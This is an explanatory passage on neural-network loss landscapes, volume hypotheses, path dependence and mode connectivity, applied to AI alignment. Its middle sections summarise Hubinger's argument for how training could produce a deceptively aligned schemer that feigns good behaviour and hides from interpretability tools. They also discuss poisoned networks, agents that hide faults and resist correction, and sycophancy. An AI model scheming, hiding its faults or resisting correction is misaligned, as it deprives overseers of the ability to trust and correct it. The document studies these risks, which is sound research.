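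Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions in which the landscape is flatter. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, to get a vector v. They measure r along v and divide r^n by the nth power of v's length to correct for the uneven sampling. P must have determinant 1, so that it changes shapes but not volumes. In the example, the ideal P turns the ellipsoid into a sphere of radius 10, so every sample gives the exact volume. For large networks, they build P from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, another common variant of gradient descent, already keeps for each weight.

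There are no exact volumes to check the estimates against, but the larger of two estimates is almost certainly closer to the truth, because the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. Each estimate therefore serves as a lower bound on the true volume, though the size of the gap is unknown.

Some weights have no effect on the outputs, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every test image. The neighbourhood then extends forever in some directions, so its ordinary volume is infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure volume with the probability distribution used to draw the starting weights. The local volume is then the chance that a randomly initialised network already behaves like the trained one. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate this chance at one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a 1 followed by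 360 million zeros.

That comes to about 39 bits of information per weight, but computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. Either the trained weights lie far in the tails of the starting distribution, where a random draw almost never lands, or the estimate is still far too low, or both.

The main test used image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose trained one normally and "poisoned" another with the method of Goldstein and colleagues, which rewards failure on held-out data. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training. It fell below the normal network at about step 30,000, when its loss on ordinary new images diverged sharply from its loss on the images it was rewarded for failing. By the end of training it had the smaller volume, with or without the preconditioner. The difference also appeared when they measured behaviour only on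 clean training images, which both networks classified equally well. They hope such estimates will one day help to detect scheming. A schemer's extra machinery might reduce its local volume in the same way, but the poisoned network's volume was identifiable as small only by comparison with a normal network's, and nobody has a version of a large model that is known not to scheme.

### Whether training follows volume

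Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, training draws its final weights from what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior, so the probability density at θ is proportional to

ρ(θ) · exp(−L(θ))

where ρ is the density of the starting distribution and L is the loss. Two regions with equal loss would then differ only in their volume under ρ. They think this is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent closes in on a minimum much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. The final weights therefore don't spread out in the way the formula requires.

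Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version of the hypothesis more plausible. It applies only between basins, the regions of weight space from which training flows down to the same low-loss area. The probability that training ends in a given area should be proportional to the volume of its basin. If the starting weights were the only source of chance, this would be true almost by definition, since the basin would be the set of starting points that lead there. But their estimator measures the neighbourhood at the bottom of the basin, and a small neighbourhood can have a large basin. Evidence that good solutions have large neighbourhoods therefore supports the hypothesis only if large neighbourhoods tend to have large basins. They suggest measuring the volume of the starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would answer the question more directly.

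Volume may also matter after a network has reached low loss. Training updates are noisy, and the noise tends to carry the weights towards wider parts of a valley. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) finds that this effect becomes more important late in training. It can keep a network from reaching another minimum even when a low-loss path leads there. A connected region can therefore have parts that training rarely visits.

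### From simple to aligned

These experiments measure accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data, not alignment. The difference matters in the two-weight network described earlier, even though the strong hypothesis is exactly true of it. If we draw u and v from the starting distribution and keep only the draws in which u + v = 1, the values of v have the same distribution as after gradient descent, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Training therefore reaches solutions in proportion to their volume, but it reaches the aligned segment only once in 130 million runs because that is the segment's share of the volume.

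Pakman and colleagues make a related criticism of the hypothesis itself, which is that the training set alone can't determine which solutions are good, because how well a network generalises also depends on the inputs used to test it. They regard a bias towards simple functions as more basic, since it can be defined without choosing a test. Anyone applying the hypothesis to alignment therefore has to show that, for the network in question, the intended behaviour is simpler than the unintended behaviours that fit the same data.

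The bias itself has good support. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take seven binary inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The networks trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit those examples. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, but the chance that random weights produce any one of them falls roughly as 2^−K. These cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, even though complex functions are far more numerous. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by starting from larger weights, the networks did much worse on simple targets.

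With the normal bias, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target. This may do little harm if the two functions differ on a few unimportant inputs, but it is a serious problem if the simpler function is "do whatever the raters approve of" and the target is "do what is good for the user". *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems are likely to be shortcuts, which rely on superficial features and fail when conditions change. It proposes steering training away from whatever a very small network can learn. Chiang and colleagues raise a similar worry in their slides, with an example in which the less robust of two decision boundaries has more than 10,000 times the volume of the other. They ask whether this is why tiny changes to an image can fool classifiers.

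Developers can change these volumes by changing the data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that on a small data set the minima that generalise best are often not the largest, and that adding data changes which minima are large. In the two-weight network, a single example in which shape and colour disagree would reduce the line of minimisers to the one intended solution, but developers would have to know which disagreement to include.

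### Alignment by default

John Wentworth's essay *Alignment by Default* (2020) gives a reason why the intended behaviour might be simple for a model that already knows a great deal. He suggests that human values may be a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would arrive at because it is useful for predicting the world. A model trained to predict large amounts of data about people would then form that concept before anyone tried to align it, and later training on human feedback would only have to connect the model's behaviour to it. The argument is stronger if separately trained models form similar concepts, and if well-behaved models lie densely around the pretrained weights. Wentworth gave this outcome only about a 10 per cent chance.

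The main difficulty, which he recognises, is that such a model can also predict the ratings people will give, mistakes included, and those predictions fit the data better than human values do. The formula for the Bayesian posterior shows how few mistakes it can take for this to matter. Suppose the concept of what raters approve of takes ten more bits to specify than human values, so that it starts with about a thousandth of the volume. Suppose also that a model using either concept assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the rating that concept predicts. The two concepts predict the same ratings except where a rater has made a mistake, and there the model using human values assigns only 1 per cent to the actual rating. Each mistake in the data therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the raters' concept by 99, so two mistakes are enough to outweigh its thousandfold disadvantage in volume.

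Real feedback contains many more than two mistakes. Large volume therefore protects the intended concept only if the ratings have almost no systematic errors, or if training stops before the model learns from them. A model might also settle on human values because it learned that concept first, but that would depend on the course of training, not on volume.

More recent versions of the argument rely less on theory. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues from the behaviour of current language models that training them to do what their developers intend is basically working. This is evidence about how often present methods produce good behaviour under the conditions observed so far. It doesn't show that well-behaved solutions occupy more of weight space than badly behaved ones, since a training method with a strong bias of its own could produce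 the same results. It also doesn't rebut Yudkowsky and Soares, who accept that today's chatbots mostly behave well.

### A basin made of corrections

*Corrigibility* (2017), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also argues that the target is large. It describes a corrigible agent as one that helps its overseers understand what it is doing, correct its mistakes and stay in control. An agent that is only roughly corrigible would still want to help them find its remaining faults, so it should become more corrigible over time. Christiano concludes that corrigible agents lie in a broad basin of attraction, and that developers don't have to hit the target exactly. "Basin" here refers to a range of agents that would tend to become more corrigible, not to a region of weight space. The argument is a reply to the idea that value is fragile, because an agent with an incomplete picture of human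 values could do little lasting harm if it reliably let people correct it.

In weight space, the loss determines which points belong to a basin, and gradient descent moves a network towards the bottom. In Christiano's basin, the agent and its overseers make the changes, and they may replace the weights altogether. A network could sit in a very wide low-loss region and resist every attempt to correct it. A corrigible network could sit in a region so narrow that a little careless fine-tuning would remove the trait, and still warn its developers about that danger.

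A toy calculation shows what Christiano's claim requires. Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how far an agent is from being fully corrigible. Below 0.5, the agent still reports its faults, so each round of correction removes a fifth of the score, and new training then adds 0.05. An agent that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.37 and eventually settles at 0.25. Above 0.5, the agent hides its faults, so correction removes nothing, and an agent that starts at 0.6 gets worse by 0.05 each round. The basin, which is the range of scores below 0.5, covers half the scale but could correspond to almost any share of weight space. The calculation also doesn't show how often training produces an agent that starts in the basin.

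Critics doubt that the basin is broad. Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing it. Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), argues that the metaphor describes ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find its faults and fix them. That process works when the faults show up in tests. If a more capable agent has faults that appear only in situations its developers can't reproduce, they may not know what to correct, even if the agent is willing to be corrected.

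## The view that the outcome depends on the course of training

On a third view, training could end in any of several kinds of solution, all with low loss, and events during training, especially early ones, determine which. For example, a model might settle on human values simply because it learned that concept first. Neither the number of aligned solutions nor their volume would predict this outcome, and on this view such cases are common.

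A deeper version of the two-weight network behaves like this. Suppose x₁, the object's shape, passes through three weights in a row that all start at u₀, and x₂, its colour, passes through three that all start at v₀. Weights that start equal stay equal, so the network predicts u³·x₁ + v³·x₂. Shape and colour still agree in every training example, and the loss is (u³ + v³ − 1)². Gradient descent changes u at a rate proportional to u² and v at a rate proportional to v², so the larger weight grows faster. With small steps,

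1/u − 1/v = 1/u₀ − 1/v₀

throughout training. If u₀ is 0.1 and v₀ is 0.05, shape ends up supplying 99.9 per cent of the output. With the starting values swapped, colour does. If a program draws both values evenly between 0 and 0.1, about 47 per cent of runs end in an aligned solution, where colour supplies less than a tenth of the output. In another 47 per cent shape supplies less than a tenth, and the rest end in a mixture.

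The timing of a change also affects the outcome. In the run that starts at 0.1 and 0.05, adding 0.1 to v at the beginning raises colour's final share from under 0.1 per cent to 98.8 per cent, while adding it at the end raises the share only to 0.7 per cent. Yet all these solutions lie on a single curve of zero loss, so early events can determine which of two kinds of solution training reaches even when the two are mode connected.

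### Several properties under one name

Alignment researchers use "path dependence" for several properties. Some researchers suspect that these usually occur together, but nobody has shown that they do, and in the three-layer network some occur without the others.

| Property | Question | Three-layer network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance across runs | Do different seeds give different behaviour? | Yes, about half the runs rely on each input |
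| Sensitivity to small changes | Does a slightly different set-up change the result? | Yes, if the two starting values are close |
| Distinct clusters | Do runs fall into a few kinds, or along a spectrum? | Mostly two kinds |
| Stability of clusters | Does further training undo a small push towards the other kind? | No, the push remains |
| Predictability from mid-training | Does a half-trained network reveal the outcome? | Yes, the larger weight stays larger |
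| Survival of early circuits | Does the final network keep what it learned first? | Yes, neither weight shrinks |

(A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation.) Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks every weight, would also make the clusters stable. Relying on one input takes smaller weights overall than relying on a mixture, so the network would drift back after a small push but move to the other cluster after a large enough one.

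Early learning has a lasting effect in this example because once shape predicts the targets, almost no loss remains to train the weights for colour. Early learning could also have lasting effects if two ways of organising knowledge are each stable once a network has formed them. Finally, some features need several parts that are useless separately, and gradient descent may never build these features unless earlier learning happens to supply the parts.

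Other mechanisms would erase early differences. Low-loss paths may be so abundant that training can reach the same preferred solution from almost anywhere, or an efficient new circuit may appear late and replace several makeshift ones. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger cites grokking, in which a network learns the exact rule behind its training examples long after memorising them. According to a footnote to the talk, grokking stops when researchers turn off weight decay. Weight decay can therefore push different runs towards one solution or keep them in separate ones, depending on which solutions have small weights.

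Whether two courses of training count as producing the same result also depends on what researchers measure. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared small models that had grokked a task with models that had learned it steadily. Both learned the same features, but some of the steadily trained models could be compressed five times as much as the grokked ones.

### Hubinger's two routes to a deceptive model

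Hubinger's talk asks how likely training is to produce what Carlsmith calls a schemer. He assumes training so varied that a model can score well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then score perfectly:

- An internally aligned model has the intended goal itself.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims at whatever its developers want, and uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is.
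- A deceptively aligned model is a schemer with some other long-term goal.

If path dependence is high, the kind of model that training produces depends on how many changes gradient descent must make to reach it and how much each change improves the score. Early in training, a model acquires rough proxy goals, such as running right in the coin game, while it also learns about the world. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect those proxies before it learned that it was in training. Hubinger finds this order unlikely because improving the proxies and improving the model's knowledge both bring diminishing returns, so gradient descent should improve both together.

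The corrigible route replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what its developers want. Hubinger compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a person. Each imprecision in the pointer lowers performance somewhat and needs another correction. The deceptive route needs only one simple change, extending an existing proxy into a long-term goal. The model then has a reason to use everything it knows about its developers' wishes, so its performance improves at once. After that, any other long-term goal would perform equally well, so training doesn't push the model to replace the one it has.

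If path dependence is low, only the finished models matter. Hubinger compares them on simplicity (how much information it takes to specify the model) and speed (how much computation the model needs for each answer). All three kinds need the same knowledge and planning ability, so their simplicity depends on their goals. A complex intended goal takes a lot of information to specify and a pointer to it takes less, but a deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal. The deceptive model is slower, because it must also work out that behaving well serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that a preference for speed would help developers, since in a translation experiment the smallest models that fit the training data generalised worst.

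He concludes that training favours deception in both cases, but he doesn't know by how much. He says the gap could be 10 bits or 10,000, which would change the odds by a factor of about a thousand or about 10^3010. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but thinks high path dependence is also plausible, and he describes the two as ends of a continuum.

In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk, then a PhD student working on AI safety, questions whether the deceptive route is so short, because extending a proxy into the long term requires a model that can already plan that far ahead. Much like Carlsmith, he adds that a pointer to what the model already knows about its developers' wishes might be just as easy to add as a long-term goal. The order of events could also favour alignment, because a language model learns a great deal about what people want during pretraining, probably before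 it has any long-term goals. Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone won't make language models deceptive, because predicting text is such a simple objective, but he is less confident about later training on human feedback.

### Early checks and copied recipes

High path dependence would make early safety work more valuable. Developers could examine a half-trained model and expect much of what they found to last, and a small intervention at that stage might change the outcome. Hubinger would use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, before a model becomes deceptive and can hide from them. He expects that training a deceptive model against deception would mostly make it better at hiding.

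On this view, training recipes would be hard to copy. A second laboratory might follow the same procedure with slightly different details and get a model with different goals. It would probably notice if the differences also damaged the model's abilities, but it might miss a change that affected only alignment.

With low path dependence, late changes could invalidate an early check, but repeating a recipe should produce the same result, whether it succeeded or failed. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, an earlier post by Hubinger, argues that if AI systems are alike in this way, the alignment of the first advanced system is critical, because later systems will probably share it.

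This trade-off assumes that more consistency over time means less consistency between runs. Hubinger grants that a training process could have both. The original two-weight network does, because nearly every run visibly heads toward the same wrong answer.

Large language models show a similar mixture. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) followed six seeds of each of three architectures through 73 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). The models went through consistent phases, but the study describes their behaviour largely in terms of simple heuristics, such as matching short sequences of words, which reveal little about the models' goals.

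Some structure that forms early in training lasts, but other properties fluctuate. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen to bring out a trait, such as humour. Directions from very early in pretraining still worked in the finished assistant. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models switch between ways of generalising, such as repeating memorised patterns and learning from the prompt, while their scores on common benchmarks stay stable. One model generalised consistently better after 4.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) than after 4.9 trillion. A single check in mid-training could therefore overstate or understate how well the model will later generalise.

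The most direct evidence on early checks concerns sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. Huang and Cai inserted a verdict on a moral question as the model's own answer, had the user disagree, and measured how often the model abandoned the verdict. Most lineages already gave way before post-training, so a check before post-training would have found the problem.

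For six models that shared a base with others, Huang and Cai tested how well earlier checkpoints predicted which questions the released model gave way on under pressure, beyond what the checkpoints' answers without pressure already predicted. Predictions from the base model reduced the remaining error by at most 15 per cent. Predictions from the model's own checkpoint after preference training, a late stage that uses comparisons between answers, reduced it by 85 to 98 per cent. Those from the best related model with the same base reduced it by at most 44 per cent. Auditors therefore can't safely infer one model's weak points from another's just because the two share a base. The related models had different post-training, so the result doesn't show that repeating one recipe would give different patterns.

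Late stages of training can also affect the outcome. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with a billion weights and trained each on a final 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. After identical fine-tuning on example answers, the safety-text copy and the web-text copy refused harmful requests about equally often. Both then went through the same preference training, which rewarded helpfulness. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy but by only 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Before the preference training, the usual tests had shown no meaningful difference between the two.

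The safety text gave this protection when it came last, but the protection largely disappeared when web text followed it. The protection shrank from 9.1 points when the final window was about 1 per cent of earlier training to about 0.5 points when it was about 0.01 per cent. The protected copy also refused more harmless requests, so the surviving behaviour was a general readiness to refuse.

Starting safety training as early as possible isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added the same kinds of safety data from the start of pretraining, after 20 per cent of it or after 60 per cent. With ordinary text generation, the later starts gave the safest models both before and after instruction training. Starting from the beginning worked best when the generation method discarded continuations the model was likely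 to flag as harmful. Models that started later were also trained on less safety data, which complicates the comparison, but more of it didn't always make a model safer.

### Why there may be no single answer

Critics of the distinction say it may be a mistake to ask whether training in general is path dependent, since some training processes could be highly path dependent and others hardly at all. Hubinger agrees, and adds that developers may therefore be able to choose a process with the kind of path dependence they want.

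The two sides also disagree about what agreement between seeds proves. One side argues that results usually replicate, and that this is strong evidence against path dependence. The other replies that almost every seed can lead to the same outcome while a simple deliberate change leads to a different one. In the two-weight network, for example, random starts almost never reach the aligned segment, but a developer who sets u₀ to 1 and v₀ to 0 gets an aligned solution every time. In a less artificial example, penalizing large weights during roughly the first 100 steps of training changed the boundary a small classifier drew between classes, and the change was still there at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. The two sides largely agree about such cases but differ over whether to call them path dependence. For safety work, these cases mean that reruns with new seeds can't rule out a useful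 or harmful early intervention.

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Kirk considers whether fine-tuning large language models is path dependent, meaning that the outcome depends on the course of training. He says he wrote the post in "about two hours" and that experiments could test its claims. He starts from findings that networks joined by a straight low-loss line tend to rely on similar features and generalise alike. Fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model, often lack such a line between them, whereas fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, have one. Kirk infers that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning less path dependent. Developers of the largest models at the time made only one pass over their pretraining data and stopped far from convergence, so he expected fine-tuning those models to be path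 dependent.

Each step could fail. As the two-weight network showed, a straight low-loss line doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. The comparison also rests on a handful of older models, and stopping short of convergence may not have the same effect in much larger models. Kirk expected models trained longer for their size, such as LLaMA, to give more consistent results than GPT-3. He also warned that consistent fine-tuning could consistently take a bad path, and that developers would find it harder to change course.

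## Are separately trained networks joined by low-loss paths?

Since 2018, researchers have looked for low-loss paths between many kinds of separately trained networks and have usually found them, as long as the paths could curve. Straight low-loss paths are rarer, and normally appear only when the two networks shared the early part of their training or when a researcher first rewrites one network in an equivalent form that matches the other.

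### Finding a curved path

Test error can rise sharply along the straight line between two trained networks, which is a good reason to think of minimisers as isolated. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Along the line between two networks of an older design, VGG-16, test error rose to 90 per cent, the same as random guessing. For two newer designs, it rose to 80 and 66 per cent.

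A single bend was enough to avoid the barrier. The search for the bend works much like ordinary training:

1. Keep the two trained networks fixed as the ends of the path, and place a third weight setting, the bend, halfway between them.
2. Pick a random point on the two straight legs that run from one end to the bend and on to the other end.
3. Compute the training loss of the network at that point, and the direction in which moving the bend would lower it.
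4. Move the bend a small step in that direction, and return to step 2.

In the earlier a·b·x network, bending the straight path between (2, ½) and (½, 2) so that it passes through (1, 1) lowers its highest loss from 0.32 to 0.016. In Garipov and colleagues' classifiers, training loss and test error stayed almost constant along the whole path.

There are many such paths. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks found paths whose bends were 29.6 units apart in weight space, while the two networks were 50 units apart. The networks along a path also compute different functions. Averaging the outputs of one endpoint with those of a network two-fifths of the way along the path reduced errors as much as averaging the outputs of both endpoints. This would not happen if all the networks on the path computed the same function with different weights.

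In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found similar paths using a method from chemistry. The method places a chain of intermediate networks between two trained networks. Each intermediate network moves to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so it can't slide towards either end. The method keeps the networks evenly spaced and adds more wherever the loss between neighbours is too high.

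Draxler and colleagues applied this method to ten trained networks of each design. For the more modern designs, no two networks shared more than 70 per cent of their mistakes, so these were different solutions. Along the paths, the training loss stayed close to its value at the ends, and the test error rose slightly. If one path runs from A to B and another from B to C, joining them gives a path from A to C whose maximum loss is no higher than the larger of their two maximums, so nine low-loss paths can connect ten networks. Draxler and colleagues conjectured that all the weight settings below a certain low loss form a single connected region.

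Finding a low-loss path shows that two networks are connected, as long as the loss has no narrow spikes between the points measured, but a failed search may only mean that the method was poor. For example, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, needed a new method for two kinds of model that don't classify images, one that generates pictures of flowers and one that matches photographs with captions. Their program moves a few layers at a time towards the other network, restores the spread of the weights, which averaging shrinks, and then retrains until the loss is low again. The retraining worked with Adam but not with SGD.

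Yao and colleagues connected only one pair of networks of each kind, and some layers did not reach their target weights, so this evidence is weaker than that for classifiers. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied an earlier version of the method to small models that had learned addition modulo 97. The training loss stayed below 0.0015 along the path.

### Straight lines after a shared start

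Two networks are much more likely to have a straight low-loss line between them if they started as copies of the same network. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for a while, then finished training two copies of it, each with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They counted the finished copies as connected if the error along the straight line between them rose by less than 2 percentage points. The table shows how much training the copies had to share to be connected.

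| Network | Images | Shared training needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Except for LeNet, copies made at the very start of training ended up separated by a barrier where the error was as high as random guessing. On CIFAR-10, Frankle and colleagues also gave each copy a full-length run after the split and found the same barriers, so the shorter time that later copies had to drift apart doesn't explain the result.

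The figures in the table use test error. On training error, ResNet-50 needed more shared training, and Inception-v3 never met the standard within the range tested. With that exception, the basin a network ends in seems to depend on its starting weights and the early part of training, not on random events in the remaining 80 per cent or more. This fits the view that early events determine the outcome, at least if the outcome is the basin.

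### Matching the neurons of two networks

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that networks with no shared training lie in one basin once permutation symmetry is taken into account. *REPAIR* (2022) states the conjecture as follows: if a network is wide enough, its neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two solutions SGD finds on the same task.

To test the conjecture, one has to find the right order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed three methods. The simplest runs both networks on the training data and pairs neurons that respond to the same inputs. The second ignores the data and compares the weights:

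1. Pick a layer at random and leave the order of all other layers as it is.
2. Give every possible pair of neurons, one from each network, a score for how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are.
3. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder the second network's layer to match.
4. Repeat with other layers until nothing changes.

Step 3 considers all the pairs together because choosing the best match first can lower the total score. Suppose neuron A1 scores 10 with B1 and 9 with B2, while A2 scores 9 with B1 and 2 with B2. Matching A1 with B1 first leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 12, while the other pairing gives 18. Steps 1 and 4 are necessary because reordering one layer changes the incoming weights of the next, and solving for all the layers at once is intractable. The procedure takes seconds to minutes. The third method starts from this result and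 searches for the neuron order that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint between the networks. It was the most accurate of the three methods and by far the slowest.

All three methods removed the barrier for small networks that classify handwritten digits. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it only when the network was much wider than usual. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67 per cent. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that a wider network would lower it further, but a thin network might need something other than reordering. A failed search doesn't rule out an order that removes the barrier, because ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 possible orders, too many to check.

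They also constructed low-loss solutions that no reordering can connect by a straight low-loss line. Ordinary training doesn't produce these solutions, so they don't contradict the conjecture, which covers only what SGD finds. But if aligned solutions are among those that training seldom reaches, as the small-target view holds, the conjecture doesn't cover them either.

More recent work confirms how much width matters. *BUMP* reports that large barriers remain after matching in ResNet-20 at standard and double width. At 16 times the standard width, some points on the straight line between matched networks have higher test accuracy than either end. Moving a tenth of the way from one network towards its matched partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving the same distance in a random direction made no difference, and moving towards an unmatched partner lowered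 accuracy slightly.

Most experiments match networks in pairs, which is also weaker evidence of a shared basin than it may sound. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* distinguishes a weak claim, that any two networks have some order of neurons that connects them, from a strong one, that each network has a single order that connects it to all the others. If only the weak claim holds, network A may connect to B in one order and to C in another, with no basin that contains all three.

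For the linear networks described in the first section, Zhao and colleagues proved that if the layers have at least two neurons, a suitable reordering of neurons brings any two solutions into the same connected piece of the zero-loss set. The separate pieces differ in the signs of certain determinants, and swapping two neurons flips such a sign.

### Straight lines between networks that are not alike

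A measured barrier can overstate how incompatible two networks are. If two neurons' responses each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, their average has a variance of only 0.75. This reduction builds up from layer to layer, and *REPAIR* shows that neurons deep in an averaged network may hardly respond to the input. Rescaling their responses to restore the original variance removes part of the barrier.

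In very wide networks, rescaling can work without any reordering. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found this for simple networks with 8,192 neurons per hidden layer and for a VGG network 16 times its usual width. With so many neurons, each network's weights barely react to the other's signals, so the averaged network carries out both computations side by side. At layer ℓ of the midpoint network, the response is

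2^(−ℓ) × (first network's response + second network's response)

In an eight-layer network, the final output is then 1/128 of the average of the two networks' outputs. The averaged network chooses the same labels as that average, but its confidence is far too low, which raises the loss. Multiplying the outputs by a constant corrects this, and so does multiplying the last layer's weights by that constant. These networks are therefore joined in weight space by a low-loss path that is not quite straight.

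Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, achieved the same effect in narrower networks. They reorder neurons to make the two networks interfere as little as possible, whereas Ainsworth and colleagues make them as similar as possible. After rescaling, the loss was low throughout the triangle whose corners are the two networks and the sum of their weights.

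Researchers were able to combine a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing by adding their weights, although the two had learned different tasks. A low-loss line between two networks may therefore mean that they are alike, or only that one set of weights has room for both.

### Transformers

Reordering neurons is one of several ways to rewrite a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, without changing its outputs. Its attention heads, which pass information between words, can also be reordered. Inside a head, a change to one weight matrix can cancel a change to another. The layers pass information to each other through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. If the normalisation steps are written in a suitable form, rotating the whole stream, and every layer's weights to match, also leaves the outputs unchanged.

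Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used these symmetries to match separately trained models. They began with weight matching, then trained the reorderings and rotations to lower the loss near the midpoint between the models. The table gives the barriers for two image classifiers and a small GPT-2-style language model.

| Matching method | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Language |
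| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Neurons' responses | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, reorderings only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For a language model, a barrier of 4.35 means the probability it typically gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 77. With a barrier of 0.41, the factor is 1.5, which is still a noticeable loss of quality.

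Adding a bend to the path removes most of the remaining barrier. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, combined this matching with Garipov and colleagues' one-bend path for GPT-2-type models of about 30 million weights. Across five collections of text, the bend reduced the barriers from between 0.18 and 0.45 on the straight line to between 0.01 and 0.06. At a barrier of 0.06, the typical probability of the correct token falls by only about 6 per cent.

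Li and Shen reduced the barriers on straight lines between models by transforming both models instead of fitting one to the other. This brought the barrier close to zero for language models with 160 million weights, but small barriers remained for those with billions. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a large image classifier stayed above 69 per cent accuracy along the entire line.

Some of these barriers may be harder to remove. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) notes that many leading models mark word order with rotary position encoding, which Li and Shen say can restrict the changes that cancel out inside a head. The largest models in use also have far more than a billion weights, and nobody has shown that the barriers between models of that size would be small.

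### When different optimisers reach different pieces

Most of these experiments compare networks trained by the same method. Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained with different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. They used AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser. If AdamW with weight decay converges, it ends at a setting where no single weight exceeds a certain size. Muon instead limits how much a layer can stretch its input. The two may therefore tend towards different minimisers of the same loss.

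In a narrow network, those minimisers can lie in separate pieces. A simplified version of Zhang and colleagues' construction uses two hidden ReLU neurons and four input points, one unit north, east, south and west of the origin, each with a target of 1. A ReLU neuron that responds to an input gives 0 for the opposite input, so each neuron can respond to only one of north and south and one of east and west. To get all four targets right, either one neuron must respond to north and east and the other to south and west, or one must respond to north and west and the other to south and east.

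To move from the first arrangement to the second, a neuron has to switch from responding to north to responding to south, or from east to west. If it switches from north to south, at some point it responds to neither. The other neuron can respond to only one of them, so the network outputs 0 for an input whose target is 1. If the loss is half the total squared error, it must reach at least ½ somewhere on every path between the two arrangements, including curved ones.

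Zhang and colleagues proved that, with suitable inputs and weight-decay strengths, the zero-loss solutions that meet AdamW's limit form one connected region and those that meet Muon's form another. Any two solutions from the same optimiser are joined by a zero-loss path, after a reordering if necessary. Any path between solutions from different optimisers must again reach a loss of at least ½. Developers usually choose an optimiser for speed, but in such a case their choice could also determine which kind of solution they get.

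Spare neurons remove the barrier, as in the first section, because a third neuron can cover north while the first switches to south. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, the solutions meeting one optimiser's limit form a connected set. The sets for two optimisers may or may not touch, but both lie within a single connected set of zero-loss solutions.

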